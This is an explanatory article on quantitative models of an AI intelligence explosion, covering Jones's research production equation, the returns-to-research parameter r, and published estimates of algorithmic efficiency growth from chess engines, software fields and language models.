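# Quantitative models of an intelligence explosion: research productivity and how it depends on intelligence

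## The feedback loop that these models describe

An intelligence explosion is a possible feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research, the research yields better AI systems, and those systems do the next round of research. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have built quantitative models of the loop to find out whether each round would improve AI enough to make up for the next round being harder. The main concern is speed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes advances that would otherwise take years arriving within months, perhaps too fast for society to keep up.

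In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

That conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. A machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, or take a very long time to do it. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), rebuilt the argument step by step to find where it could fail. Each system in his chain builds a successor that is more intelligent by at least a fixed margin, so that after enough steps the chain reaches intelligence far beyond the human level. This depends on what he calls the proportionality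 thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In his example of how the thesis could fail, a 10 per cent gain leads to only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Those gains never compound to more than about 21 per cent, so there is no intelligence explosion even though every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed.

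Chalmers leans towards the thesis. His impression, which is not based on measurement, is that small differences in people's design ability, such as the one between Alan Turing and an average person, lead to large differences in what they design. He grants that the thesis may hold on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

Good's argument also leaves out how long each machine takes to design the next, so its premises allow very different rates of growth. Suppose every machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer. If each generation takes two years, intelligence grows steadily at just under 5 per cent a year. If each machine also works twice as fast as its designer, the generations take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into four years.

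### Where AI progress comes from

AI systems improve when researchers apply more computing power and data to existing methods or find better methods. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the effect of scale with two OpenAI language models. GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2, but it could translate and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text.

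Companies get more computing power by spending more money or by buying better chips, and lately they have done both. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, estimates that the computing power behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. According to its *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Data Insights* also reports that the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

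Better methods, or "software", include more than algorithms in the narrow sense. Forethought counts a model's architecture, its training procedure, the choice of data, the prompts, and the scaffolding (the program around a model that lets it use tools or work through a long task). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) argues that better data could account for most of the measured gains. It gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities and needed about 3 per cent of the computing power used to train the larger model.

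Finding better methods takes people and many experiments. The training run that produces a named model is the last step of a long search. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies also use computing power for trial runs at various scales, for generating synthetic data and for models they never release. One estimate for 2024 puts final training runs at a tenth of OpenAI's research computing. AI systems now do some of the research too, and running them also takes computing power.

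Models of the loop represent each of these inputs by a letter. The table uses the letters from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Other papers use the same letters differently. For example, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord writes A for capability and C for computing power.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
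| A | algorithmic efficiency: how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of AI performance |
| C | capability: what an AI system can do, as distinct from what it costs to run |
| R | research effort: the combined input from human researchers, AI researchers and experiments |
| L | human researchers |
| K | computing power for running AI researchers |
| E | computing power for experiments |
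| T | computing power for training |

Research effort improves algorithmic efficiency, more efficient algorithms produce more capable models, and those models add to research effort. The second step requires training compute, because a better method yields a better model only after a training run.

### Efficiency, effective compute and elasticity

When algorithmic efficiency doubles, reaching a given level of performance takes half as much computing power. If last year's method needed 1,000 chips for a month and this year's needs 500, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues use GPT-2 as a fixed benchmark and find that the computing power needed to train a model to predict text equally well fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The term "algorithmic efficiency" is a little misleading because it also includes gains from better data.

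Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company doubles its training compute while its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute rises sixfold. Most models of the loop use this measure because it puts hardware and algorithmic improvements on one scale. Estimates of it are very uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that training efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. With training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow between tenfold and 250-fold a year.

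Multiplying the two assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computing power at every scale, but there is good evidence that some methods do not. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold in training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26-fold in runs thirty times as large. Some of the past growth in efficiency therefore came from growth in computing power, which increased the advantage of a few good methods. A forecast that holds the number of chips fixed cannot simply extend the historical trend in A. However, the experiments were tiny compared with frontier training runs, so the size of the effect at that scale has to be extrapolated.

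Efficiency is different from capability, though companies can often turn one into the other. A company with a more efficient training method can build last year's AI model for less money, or spend the same amount and build a more capable one. Many models of the feedback loop include only the first possibility. In them, the AI researchers don't become more intelligent, but lower running costs allow more copies of them. Ord points out that this describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, but not an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

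An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. If 1 per cent more researchers produce 0.5 per cent more progress, the elasticity of progress to researchers is 0.5, and doubling the researchers raises progress by about 41 per cent. Elasticities are convenient for analysing loops because they multiply along a chain, so a single low elasticity can make the combined effect small. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 0.8 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability raises research effort by 0.5 per cent, then 1 per cent more efficiency raises research effort by 0.4 per cent.

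### Four claims that often run together

The loop is also commonly called "recursive self-improvement", but writers have used that phrase for anything from a technology that contributes to its own progress to one that has fully automated it. Cunningham and colleagues instead define four narrower terms, which correspond to four claims of increasing strength.

*AI helps with AI research.* This creates a feedback loop, because the AI that research produces is then used in further research. Most technologies have such loops. Better computer chips, for instance, run better chip-design software. AI's contribution to its own research is no longer in doubt. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed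 with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Neither figure measures how much faster AI improves as a result.

Cunningham and colleagues use the term "R&D automatability" for the point at which AI could do all of the R&D. They define it as AI being able to autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at an equal cost. Companies might still employ people after that point because of regulation or slow adoption. AI had not reached it by the autumn of 2026. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days, though they take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years.

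Full automation would probably bring a large, one-time jump in the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers on the computing power it already has, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. But if the difficulty of finding improvements then grew faster than the AI workforce, progress would slow down from this much higher speed.

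*Progress sustains its own acceleration* when the growth rate keeps rising although no outside input, such as people or chips, grows. Growth of 10 per cent in one year, 12 per cent in the next and 15 per cent in the year after would qualify if better AI were the only cause. In terms of elasticity, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency must raise the amount of new efficiency found per month by more than 1 per cent. Good's inference fails because full automation does not guarantee this. Full automation is not strictly necessary either, since a strong enough loop could meet the condition while people still did part of the work. The acceleration also need not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of model-building that it is good at and is then held up by the rest.

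A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration of this kind driven by better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips fixed. Forethought holds the stock fixed as a simplification. In reality, more chips would keep arriving, which would make an explosion more likely. The software case gets most of the attention because its loop is short. A company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips must first be made in factories and installed in data centres.

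Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the claim that progress tends to infinity at a finite date, whereas Chan and colleagues use it for any dramatic acceleration that AI drives. Two papers may therefore disagree about an "explosion" while predicting the same events. "Singular growth" is a clearer name for the mathematical claim, which Ord shows is stronger than acceleration. If each doubling of capability takes half as long as the one before (twelve months, then six, then three), infinitely many doublings fit into two years, and growth is singular. If the n-th doubling instead takes twelve months divided by n (twelve months, six, four, three and so on), progress still accelerates without end, but the total time grows without limit, so capability does not become infinite at any finite date.

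Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to actually become infinite. An equation with singular growth may fit part of the path well before some limit takes over, just as an exponential curve fits the early growth of an animal population that will later run short of food. The important practical question is how far capability would rise before that limit takes over.

### What the numbers add

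A quantitative model names the numbers on which an intelligence explosion depends, so someone who disagrees can say which number is wrong and by how much. Good's argument gives a reader little to assess beyond the word "unquestionably". In Cunningham and colleagues' model, with chips fixed, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds one: the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. In September 2026 they judged, from very rough figures, that the loop was still too weak for this but was getting stronger.

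A model can also have the wrong form, which good parameter estimates will not fix. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how people, AI systems and experiments combine to produce algorithmic progress. Ord's examples show that a slight change to an equation can change whether growth is singular. Any model of the loop has to address the following questions.

1. How does research effort turn into algorithmic efficiency, and under what condition does the growth of efficiency accelerate without outside help?
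2. How many doublings of efficiency has each doubling of cumulative research effort bought in the past?
3. On what scale can anyone put a number on an AI system's intelligence?
4. How much more research does a more intelligent researcher produce, compared with a larger number of equally intelligent ones?
5. What happens while AI can do some research tasks but not others?
6. Would a shortage of computing power for experiments hold back a fast-growing population of AI researchers?
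7. How long does each round of improvement take, and how short could it become?
8. How much do the slower loops add, through better chips and a richer economy, and do gains in AI research carry over to other abilities?
9. How much has AI already sped up the work inside AI companies?
10. With all these parts in one simulation, how fast and how far would AI improve before something stopped it?

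## The research production equation and when it accelerates

Most models of the loop turn research effort into progress with an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed to explain why economic growth does not speed up. In the growth theories of the early 1990s, each researcher adds a fixed percentage to the stock of ideas every year, so an economy with twice as many researchers grows twice as fast. Over the twentieth century, the number of researchers rose exponentially, yet growth rates in industrialised countries stayed roughly constant. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) changed the theory to fit that record by making each researcher's percentage contribution shrink as ideas accumulate.

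Applied to AI, with A as algorithmic efficiency, the equation is:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the amount of new efficiency that researchers find per unit of time. The symbols on the right have these meanings:

- R is research effort at that moment.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research: the progress that one unit of effort yields when A equals 1.
- λ, the duplication parameter, determines how far progress rises with simultaneous effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort yields twice the progress. If λ is 0.6, it yields only 52 per cent more, because some researchers repeat or obstruct one another's work.
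- β, the difficulty parameter, determines how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, a given effort raises efficiency by the same percentage for ever, as in the older theories. If β is between 0 and 1, the absolute gains grow as methods improve but the percentage gains shrink. Above 1, even the absolute gains shrink.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which matters more here than the absolute gain:

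growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

If research effort stays constant, growth slows as A rises, because A is the only thing that changes on the right side of the equation and its exponent is negative. Suppose β is 0.5 and efficiency starts out growing at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year, which would triple it annually if the rate held. This is close to the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports. Each doubling then takes 41 per cent longer than the one before, and efficiency reaches 14 times its starting level after five years and 42 times after ten. Ten years of steady tripling would have multiplied it by about 59,000.

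Efficiency can grow at a constant rate only if effort keeps rising. In *Growth* (Jones 1998), the extra effort comes from an outside source, population growth, and exponential growth cannot last without it. To offset the growing difficulty, R^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so a 1 per cent gain in efficiency requires β/λ per cent more effort. The inverse of that ratio, r = λ/β, is the returns to research. If effort grows by 10 per cent a year and r is 1.2, efficiency growth settles at about 12 per cent a year.

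Forethought defines r slightly differently, as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The two definitions agree if effort has grown exponentially for a long time, or if λ is 1. Otherwise they can differ, because research done in a short burst then achieves less than the same amount of work spread over several years.

### Closing the loop

In Jones's theory, people do the research, and their number does not depend directly on A. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), modeled what happens when machines take over research tasks. As long as some tasks still require people, those tasks can slow research as a whole. Once machines do every task, capital replaces people in the equation, and growth can accelerate without population growth. The feedback runs through the wider economy, because new ideas raise output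 and part of that output pays for more machines.

The software version needs no new machines. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* defines A as the number of human-equivalent research hours that a given amount of computation yields. A fixed stock of chips K then runs K·A AI researchers, and that number doubles each time efficiency doubles. Ord points out that Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and later Hans Moravec, made the same substitution for AI systems that speed up the improvement of computer chips. Tom Davidson called the fixed-chip case a "software-only singularity" in his 2023 model of AI progress. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats this possibility as plausible enough to prepare for.

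Putting R = K·A into the equation gives:

growth rate of A = δ · K^λ · A^(λ−β)

Since K is constant, the sign of λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as efficiency rises. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises. If λ is smaller, it falls. If they are equal, growth is exponential. The condition for acceleration, λ > β, is the same as r > 1.

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce. To keep progress at the same pace as research gets harder, the workforce must double 1/r times for each doubling of efficiency. If r is 1.2, that is 0.83 of a doubling, or 78 per cent more researchers. The workforce actually grows by 100 per cent, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.8, keeping pace would take 138 per cent more researchers, but the workforce still grows by only 100 per cent, so progress slows.

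Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, it takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if the work per doubling more than doubles each time.

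This is a special case of Cunningham and colleagues' three-part condition. Here 1 per cent more efficiency always means 1 per cent more research effort, so the two elasticities that link efficiency to effort multiply to 1 and the condition depends only on r.

### Why the same returns can mean different speeds

Whether growth accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. When λ is larger than β, the equation has the solution:

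A(t) = A(0) · [1 − (λ−β) · g · t]^(−1/(λ−β))

Here g is the initial growth rate. The bracket reaches zero at t = 1/((λ−β)·g), when efficiency becomes infinite. Aghion and colleagues derive the same kind of date in their simplified model. The date is a convenient measure of how fast the loop runs, though the infinite efficiency is not a forecast.

With λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and the initial growth rate of 1.1 a year, λ − β is 0.1, so the equation diverges after 1/(0.1 × 1.1), or about nine years. The first doubling of efficiency takes a little over seven months, and each later one takes 7 per cent less time than the one before.

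If both parameters are halved, to λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, the returns to research are still 1.2, but λ − β is only 0.05 and the equation takes eighteen years to diverge. The table compares these cases with others, all with fixed chips and the same initial growth rate.

| λ | β | r = λ/β | Each doubling compared with the last | Efficiency after five years | Time to divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
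| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 80 times | never |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | same length | 245 times | never |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 3% shorter | 620 times | 18 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 2,900 times | 9 years |
| 1.0 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3 million times | 5.5 years |

The last three rows have the same returns to research, yet their efficiency after five years differs by a factor of nearly 5,000. The cases are hard to tell apart early on. After one year, efficiency has risen 2.8-fold in the first row, where growth fizzles, and 3.2-fold in the fourth, where it explodes.

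This matters because researchers generally know more about the ratio than about either parameter. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets λ = 0.4 and divides it by a published estimate of 1.25 for r to get a difficulty parameter of 0.32. In the simple loop above, those values would lead to divergence after about eleven years. With λ = 0.8, the same estimate of r would give a difficulty parameter of 0.64 and lead to divergence in about half the time. Good evidence that r is above 1 would therefore establish that growth accelerates under this equation, but it would not determine how quickly.

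Forethought's projections are on the fast side because they leave out duplication, which amounts to setting λ to 1. In one projection, the first doubling takes a month and each later doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the one before, which corresponds to r = 3. With the same r and λ at 0.5, each doubling would take 79 per cent as long as the one before, so the fourth doubling would take about 15 days instead of 8.

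The initial growth rate matters just as much, and the one-time jump from full automation would raise it. Forethought roughly estimates that the jump might cut the doubling time of efficiency from about six months to one or two, a three- to sixfold speed-up. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a fivefold speed-up cuts the time to divergence from nine years to under two, without changing r. The size of the jump also depends on λ. Progress five times as fast requires about 15 times as much research effort if λ is 0.6, but over 200 times as much if λ is 0.3.

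A jump of this kind can make progress so fast that an outside observer might well call it an explosion, even where each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer. But if growth starts five times as fast, efficiency rises 80-fold in the first year, compared with a tripling at the old pace.

### Two meanings of r

Papers on the intelligence explosion use the letter r for two different quantities. Epoch AI, Forethought, and Chan and colleagues use it for the returns to research, λ/β, a term that Epoch AI credits to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). Ord writes the closed loop as dA/dt = k·A^r, where k is a constant and r is the whole exponent of A, 1 + λ − β.

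Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, so the two conventions always give the same answer on whether growth accelerates. But the same returns to research can correspond to different values of Ord's exponent. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the returns are 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, the returns are still 1.2 but the exponent is 1.05. Unlike the returns, the exponent is enough to calculate the date of divergence once the initial growth rate is known. Cunningham and colleagues call this exponent the total elasticity, meaning the percentage rise in new efficiency found per month when existing efficiency rises by 1 per cent.

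Estimates from historical data are usually of the ratio r = λ/β, and reading one as Ord's exponent would be a serious mistake. If r is 1.5 and λ is 0.6, the exponent is only 1.2, and the time to divergence is two and a half times as long as with an exponent of 1.5.

Economists often write the exponent of A in Jones's original equation as φ, which equals 1 − β. Aghion and colleagues find that full automation leads to an explosion if φ is above zero, which means β is below 1. Since λ is 1 in their model, the condition is again r > 1.

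### More researchers of the same ability

In all these equations A is efficiency, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. The loop could increase the number of competent AI researchers from a thousand to a billion without producing any with better ideas than the first thousand.

AI companies use their research to make models more capable as well as to make copies cheaper. Forethought notes that OpenAI's step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly made an existing level of performance cheaper, while the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 made the model more capable, and that developers are generally much more excited by the second kind of step. The equation leaves out that second kind. Forethought includes it by counting a gain in capability as one "doubling" if it raises the AI systems' total cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. The mathematics stays the same, but this method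 assumes an exchange rate between better researchers and more of them, which can't be derived from the equation.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency from capability, which it treats as the share of research tasks that AI can do. In its model, research effort is high only when both are high, since efficient copies add little if they can't do many of the tasks.

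A smaller mismatch is that the number of copies depends on the computing power needed to run a model, whereas most historical data concern the computing power needed to train one. Forethought roughly estimates that both kinds of efficiency double about every six months, which would make the training data a fair substitute. But an improvement in training does not necessarily reduce the computing power needed to run the finished model.

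### What the power law assumes

Raising R and A to constant powers means that the same proportional rule holds at every scale. If the first doubling of efficiency makes the next one 41 per cent harder, so does every later doubling. Forethought argues that this is a reasonable starting point. Researchers tend to find the easier ideas first, and each idea tends to improve efficiency by a percentage rather than by a fixed amount. Many technologies have followed a similar pattern. For several decades, the costs of solar panels and transistors fell by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. However, these trends mostly track production rather than research, and Forethought acknowledges that choosing the wrong form of equation could overturn its analysis. Cunningham and colleagues do not assume constant powers, which allows for the growth spurts they expect.

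A power law also has no ceiling. Ord considers this a by-product of the simple form, since more flexible equations easily produce a level at which progress stops. Forethought expects r to fall eventually, reaching zero at the physical limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do. The distance to that limit matters a great deal when λ − β is small. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 (r = 1.2), the growth rate doubles only after efficiency has risen about a thousandfold, and rises tenfold only after a ten-billionfold increase. If efficiency could improve only a thousandfold, the pace of progress would at most double.

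Setting R equal to K·A treats research as purely cognitive work. Epoch AI warns that if progress also depends on experiments, and better software does not greatly reduce the resources they need, this simple model overstates the case for a software explosion. The equation also assumes that each improvement feeds back into research instantly, with no wait for a training run.

Finally, β may not be the same for AI researchers as it was for people. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why ideas get harder to find. One is the burden of knowledge, which means that people have to learn more and more before they can add anything new. An AI system that can take in far more of the existing literature might largely escape this. The other is that researchers find the best ideas first, and being better at research doesn't change which ideas are left. To the extent that past difficulty came from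 the burden of knowledge, estimates of β from historical data would be too high for AI researchers. Forethought points to a reason they could be too low. In the past, growing computing power kept giving researchers new ideas to try by making methods possible that work only at larger scales. With the number of chips fixed, that supply would stop, and improvements could get harder to find much faster than before.

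## Estimating the returns to research from past progress

No AI company has yet handed all its research over to AI, so estimates of the returns to research come from periods in which people did most of the work. The usual method divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g_A, by the growth rate of research effort, g_R. The reason follows from the research production equation, g_A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β). Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives:

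rate of change of log g_A = λ · g_R − β · g_A

On a steady path, where efficiency grows at a constant rate, the left side is zero. Rearranging gives:

g_A / g_R = λ / β = r

For language models, for example, Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) that training efficiency triples every year, which is 1.58 doublings. According to figures cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, which is 1.23 doublings. Dividing 1.58 by 1.23 gives an r of about 1.3. However, the periods match poorly, because the efficiency figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and the staff figure from the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT.

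When growth is not steady, the ratio can be far from r. If efficiency growth is slowing, the ratio overestimates r, because some of the measured progress comes from early gains that the growth of effort cannot sustain. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found a large error of this kind for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23 per cent, so the ratio is 2.4. Fitting the whole equation to the same data gave an r of only 0.83. At that value, testing that grows by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of about 19 per cent.

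Near the steady path, efficiency growth approaches its steady rate at a speed of λ times the growth rate of effort. This is slow for Stockfish, where the fitted parameters imply that growth starting at 55 per cent a year would still be about 26 per cent after ten years. At AI companies, where effort more than doubles every year, the same λ would close most of the gap to the steady rate in about three years. The ratio should therefore be less misleading for AI companies than for chess, if effort keeps growing at a constant rate.

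Even a perfectly measured ratio would give only r, not λ and β separately, but the pace of any acceleration depends on the difference between them. When effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, many combinations of λ and β fit the data equally well. In US data for 1948 to 2014, research effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that those 67 yearly figures are about as informative for separating λ from β as three independent ones.

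### Estimates for software

The chess estimate uses the best data. When developers improve the chess engine Stockfish, they measure how many Elo points (the standard rating of chess strength) the new version gains. Extra computing time also raises the rating by a known amount, so each gain can be converted into an equivalent saving in computing time. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests of proposed changes that the project ran each day. They had about 250 observations, and the number of tests did not closely track efficiency, so they could estimate both λ (0.39) and β (0.48).

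The standard error on the chess r is 0.15, so the true value could be above 1. The data support the assumption that more testing brings faster progress, though part of the correlation may arise because developers run more tests when improvements come easily.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average growth rate of efficiency over the whole period. They compared each rate with the number of people publishing on the subject, starting from a wide prior that put r between about 0.03 and 37. The median estimates were all above 1. One data point per field is not enough to test whether the equation fits, so the uncertainty intervals assume that it does.

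The highest of these estimates, 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems, has the weakest basis. One paper reported that algorithms contributed at least as much to progress as hardware did. Erdil and colleagues combined that with the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware to get a two-year doubling time for the algorithms.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used the same Bayesian approach in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, measuring effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of r are 1.9 for language models and 1.3 for computer vision. The interval for language models lies above 1, which makes this estimate the most direct evidence for a software explosion. But when they instead measured effort by combining OpenAI's staff and computing power, their estimate of r was just under 1.

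Forethought's range of 1 to 4 relies more on judgement. It draws on the estimates from Erdil and colleagues and on a rough calculation for algorithms in general. The median efficiency gain for these algorithms was 28 per cent a year, about four times the growth rate of US programming jobs and computer science degrees. Forethought then allows for r to be up to twice as high because prompting, scaffolding and faster ways of running models multiply the gains from better training. It allows for perhaps another factor of two because many improvements in capability don't show up in efficiency data.

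Holding the number of chips fixed has the opposite effect, so Forethought lowers its range to 0.5 to 2. Davidson made similar deductions in an informal estimate of his own. His median was about 3 after he allowed for experiments that need a lot of computing power, and he then lowered it further because the scale of hardware would no longer grow. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later used a central value of 1.2, based on computer vision, for the simulations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

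| Field | Source | Measure of effort | Central r | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | tests run | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | publishing authors | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | publishing authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | publishing authors | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
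| Satisfiability solvers | Erdil and colleagues | publishing authors | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | published papers | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | published papers | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| AI software, March 2025 | Forethought | several, with judgement | none | 1–4 |
| AI software, August 2025 | Forethought | based on computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

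The interval for chess is a 95 per cent interval, and the others from Erdil and colleagues and from Ho and Whitfill are 90 per cent. The estimates also measure different kinds of efficiency. Those for computer vision concern the computing power needed for training, while the one for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) concerns the amount of practice a system needs. Epoch AI notes that neither exactly matches the simple loop, which depends on the computing power needed to run AI systems.

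### Returns in the wider economy

The estimates for software are high by economic standards. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Erdil and colleagues use that paper's data to calculate that US productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent, a ratio of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' method, which assumes that λ is 1, gives about 0.32. At that value, research effort must double about three times to double productivity. If AI research had returns this low, full automation with a fixed number of chips would lead to a fizzle.

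Ideas get harder to find in software too, as the positive β for chess shows, but software efficiency has still grown about as fast as research effort, or faster. Productivity in the whole economy has grown much more slowly than effort. Returns have been higher still in computer hardware. Forethought cites earlier estimates by Davidson of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though it warns that they may be somewhat too high. Because returns differ so much between fields, the economy-wide figure is a poor guide to AI research.

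The economy-wide figure is not very secure either. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men. Erdil and colleagues refitted the equation to these data and got a similar r of about 0.25, but they could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean measured effort had no effect on productivity. They concluded that anyone who believes growth in the number of researchers drove US productivity must have other reasons for believing it.

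### How fast efficiency has grown

Researchers don't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually infer it from the growth in capability that growth in computing power does not explain. Errors in measuring capability or computing power therefore cause errors in the estimate of A, and AI companies have disclosed little about the computing power used for models released since 2024.

Published estimates for language models run from about 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If effort grew as fast as OpenAI's staff, the lower figure would make r about 0.5 and the higher about 2.7. The estimates differ partly in what they include. The threefold figure used above covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. For the whole process of building a model, Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate of 3.5-fold a year alongside Epoch AI's tenfold.

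The estimated rate of progress also depends on the task. Forethought reports that the computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For the computer game Dota, it halved every 25 days over a shorter period. Among algorithms in general, nearly half of the families studied showed almost no improvement over several decades.

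Prices are the main evidence for the cost of running a model, but they also reflect better chips, changing profit margins and companies' decisions to spend more on training to make the finished model cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites raw price falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year for a fixed level of performance. Adjusted for hardware, one estimate for openly available models on graduate-level science questions is 3.2-fold a year, with an interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

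The range widens further because some gains depend on the scale of training. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the work of Gundlach and colleagues implies that pretraining efficiency grew about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates out the changes whose benefit depends on scale, which leaves a gain of only about 2.6-fold over that period, or 9 per cent a year. Dividing 9 per cent a year by the growth of OpenAI's staff gives an r of about 0.1, while the 2.5-fold frontier figure gives about 1.1.

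Which of these applies to a fixed stock of chips depends on why past gains favoured large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms then stop helping once A exceeds training compute, however many AI researchers are working on them. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest, more hopefully, that researchers looked for methods suited to large runs because computing power was growing. If the number of chips were fixed, researchers might look for methods that make better use of them, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If so, the figure of 0.1 would be far too pessimistic.

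The growth of efficiency matters most in the ratio. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports simulations that treat gains in capability separately. In these simulations, learning the true growth of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether a software explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent.

### What to count as research effort

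The simplest measure of effort is the number of people, but the estimate of r depends on which people are counted. If efficiency triples every year, OpenAI's staff growth gives an r of 1.3. Research and engineering staff across the sector have grown by only about 23 per cent a year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and the same calculation with that figure would give an r of more than 5. In a young field, narrow measures tend to grow faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base.

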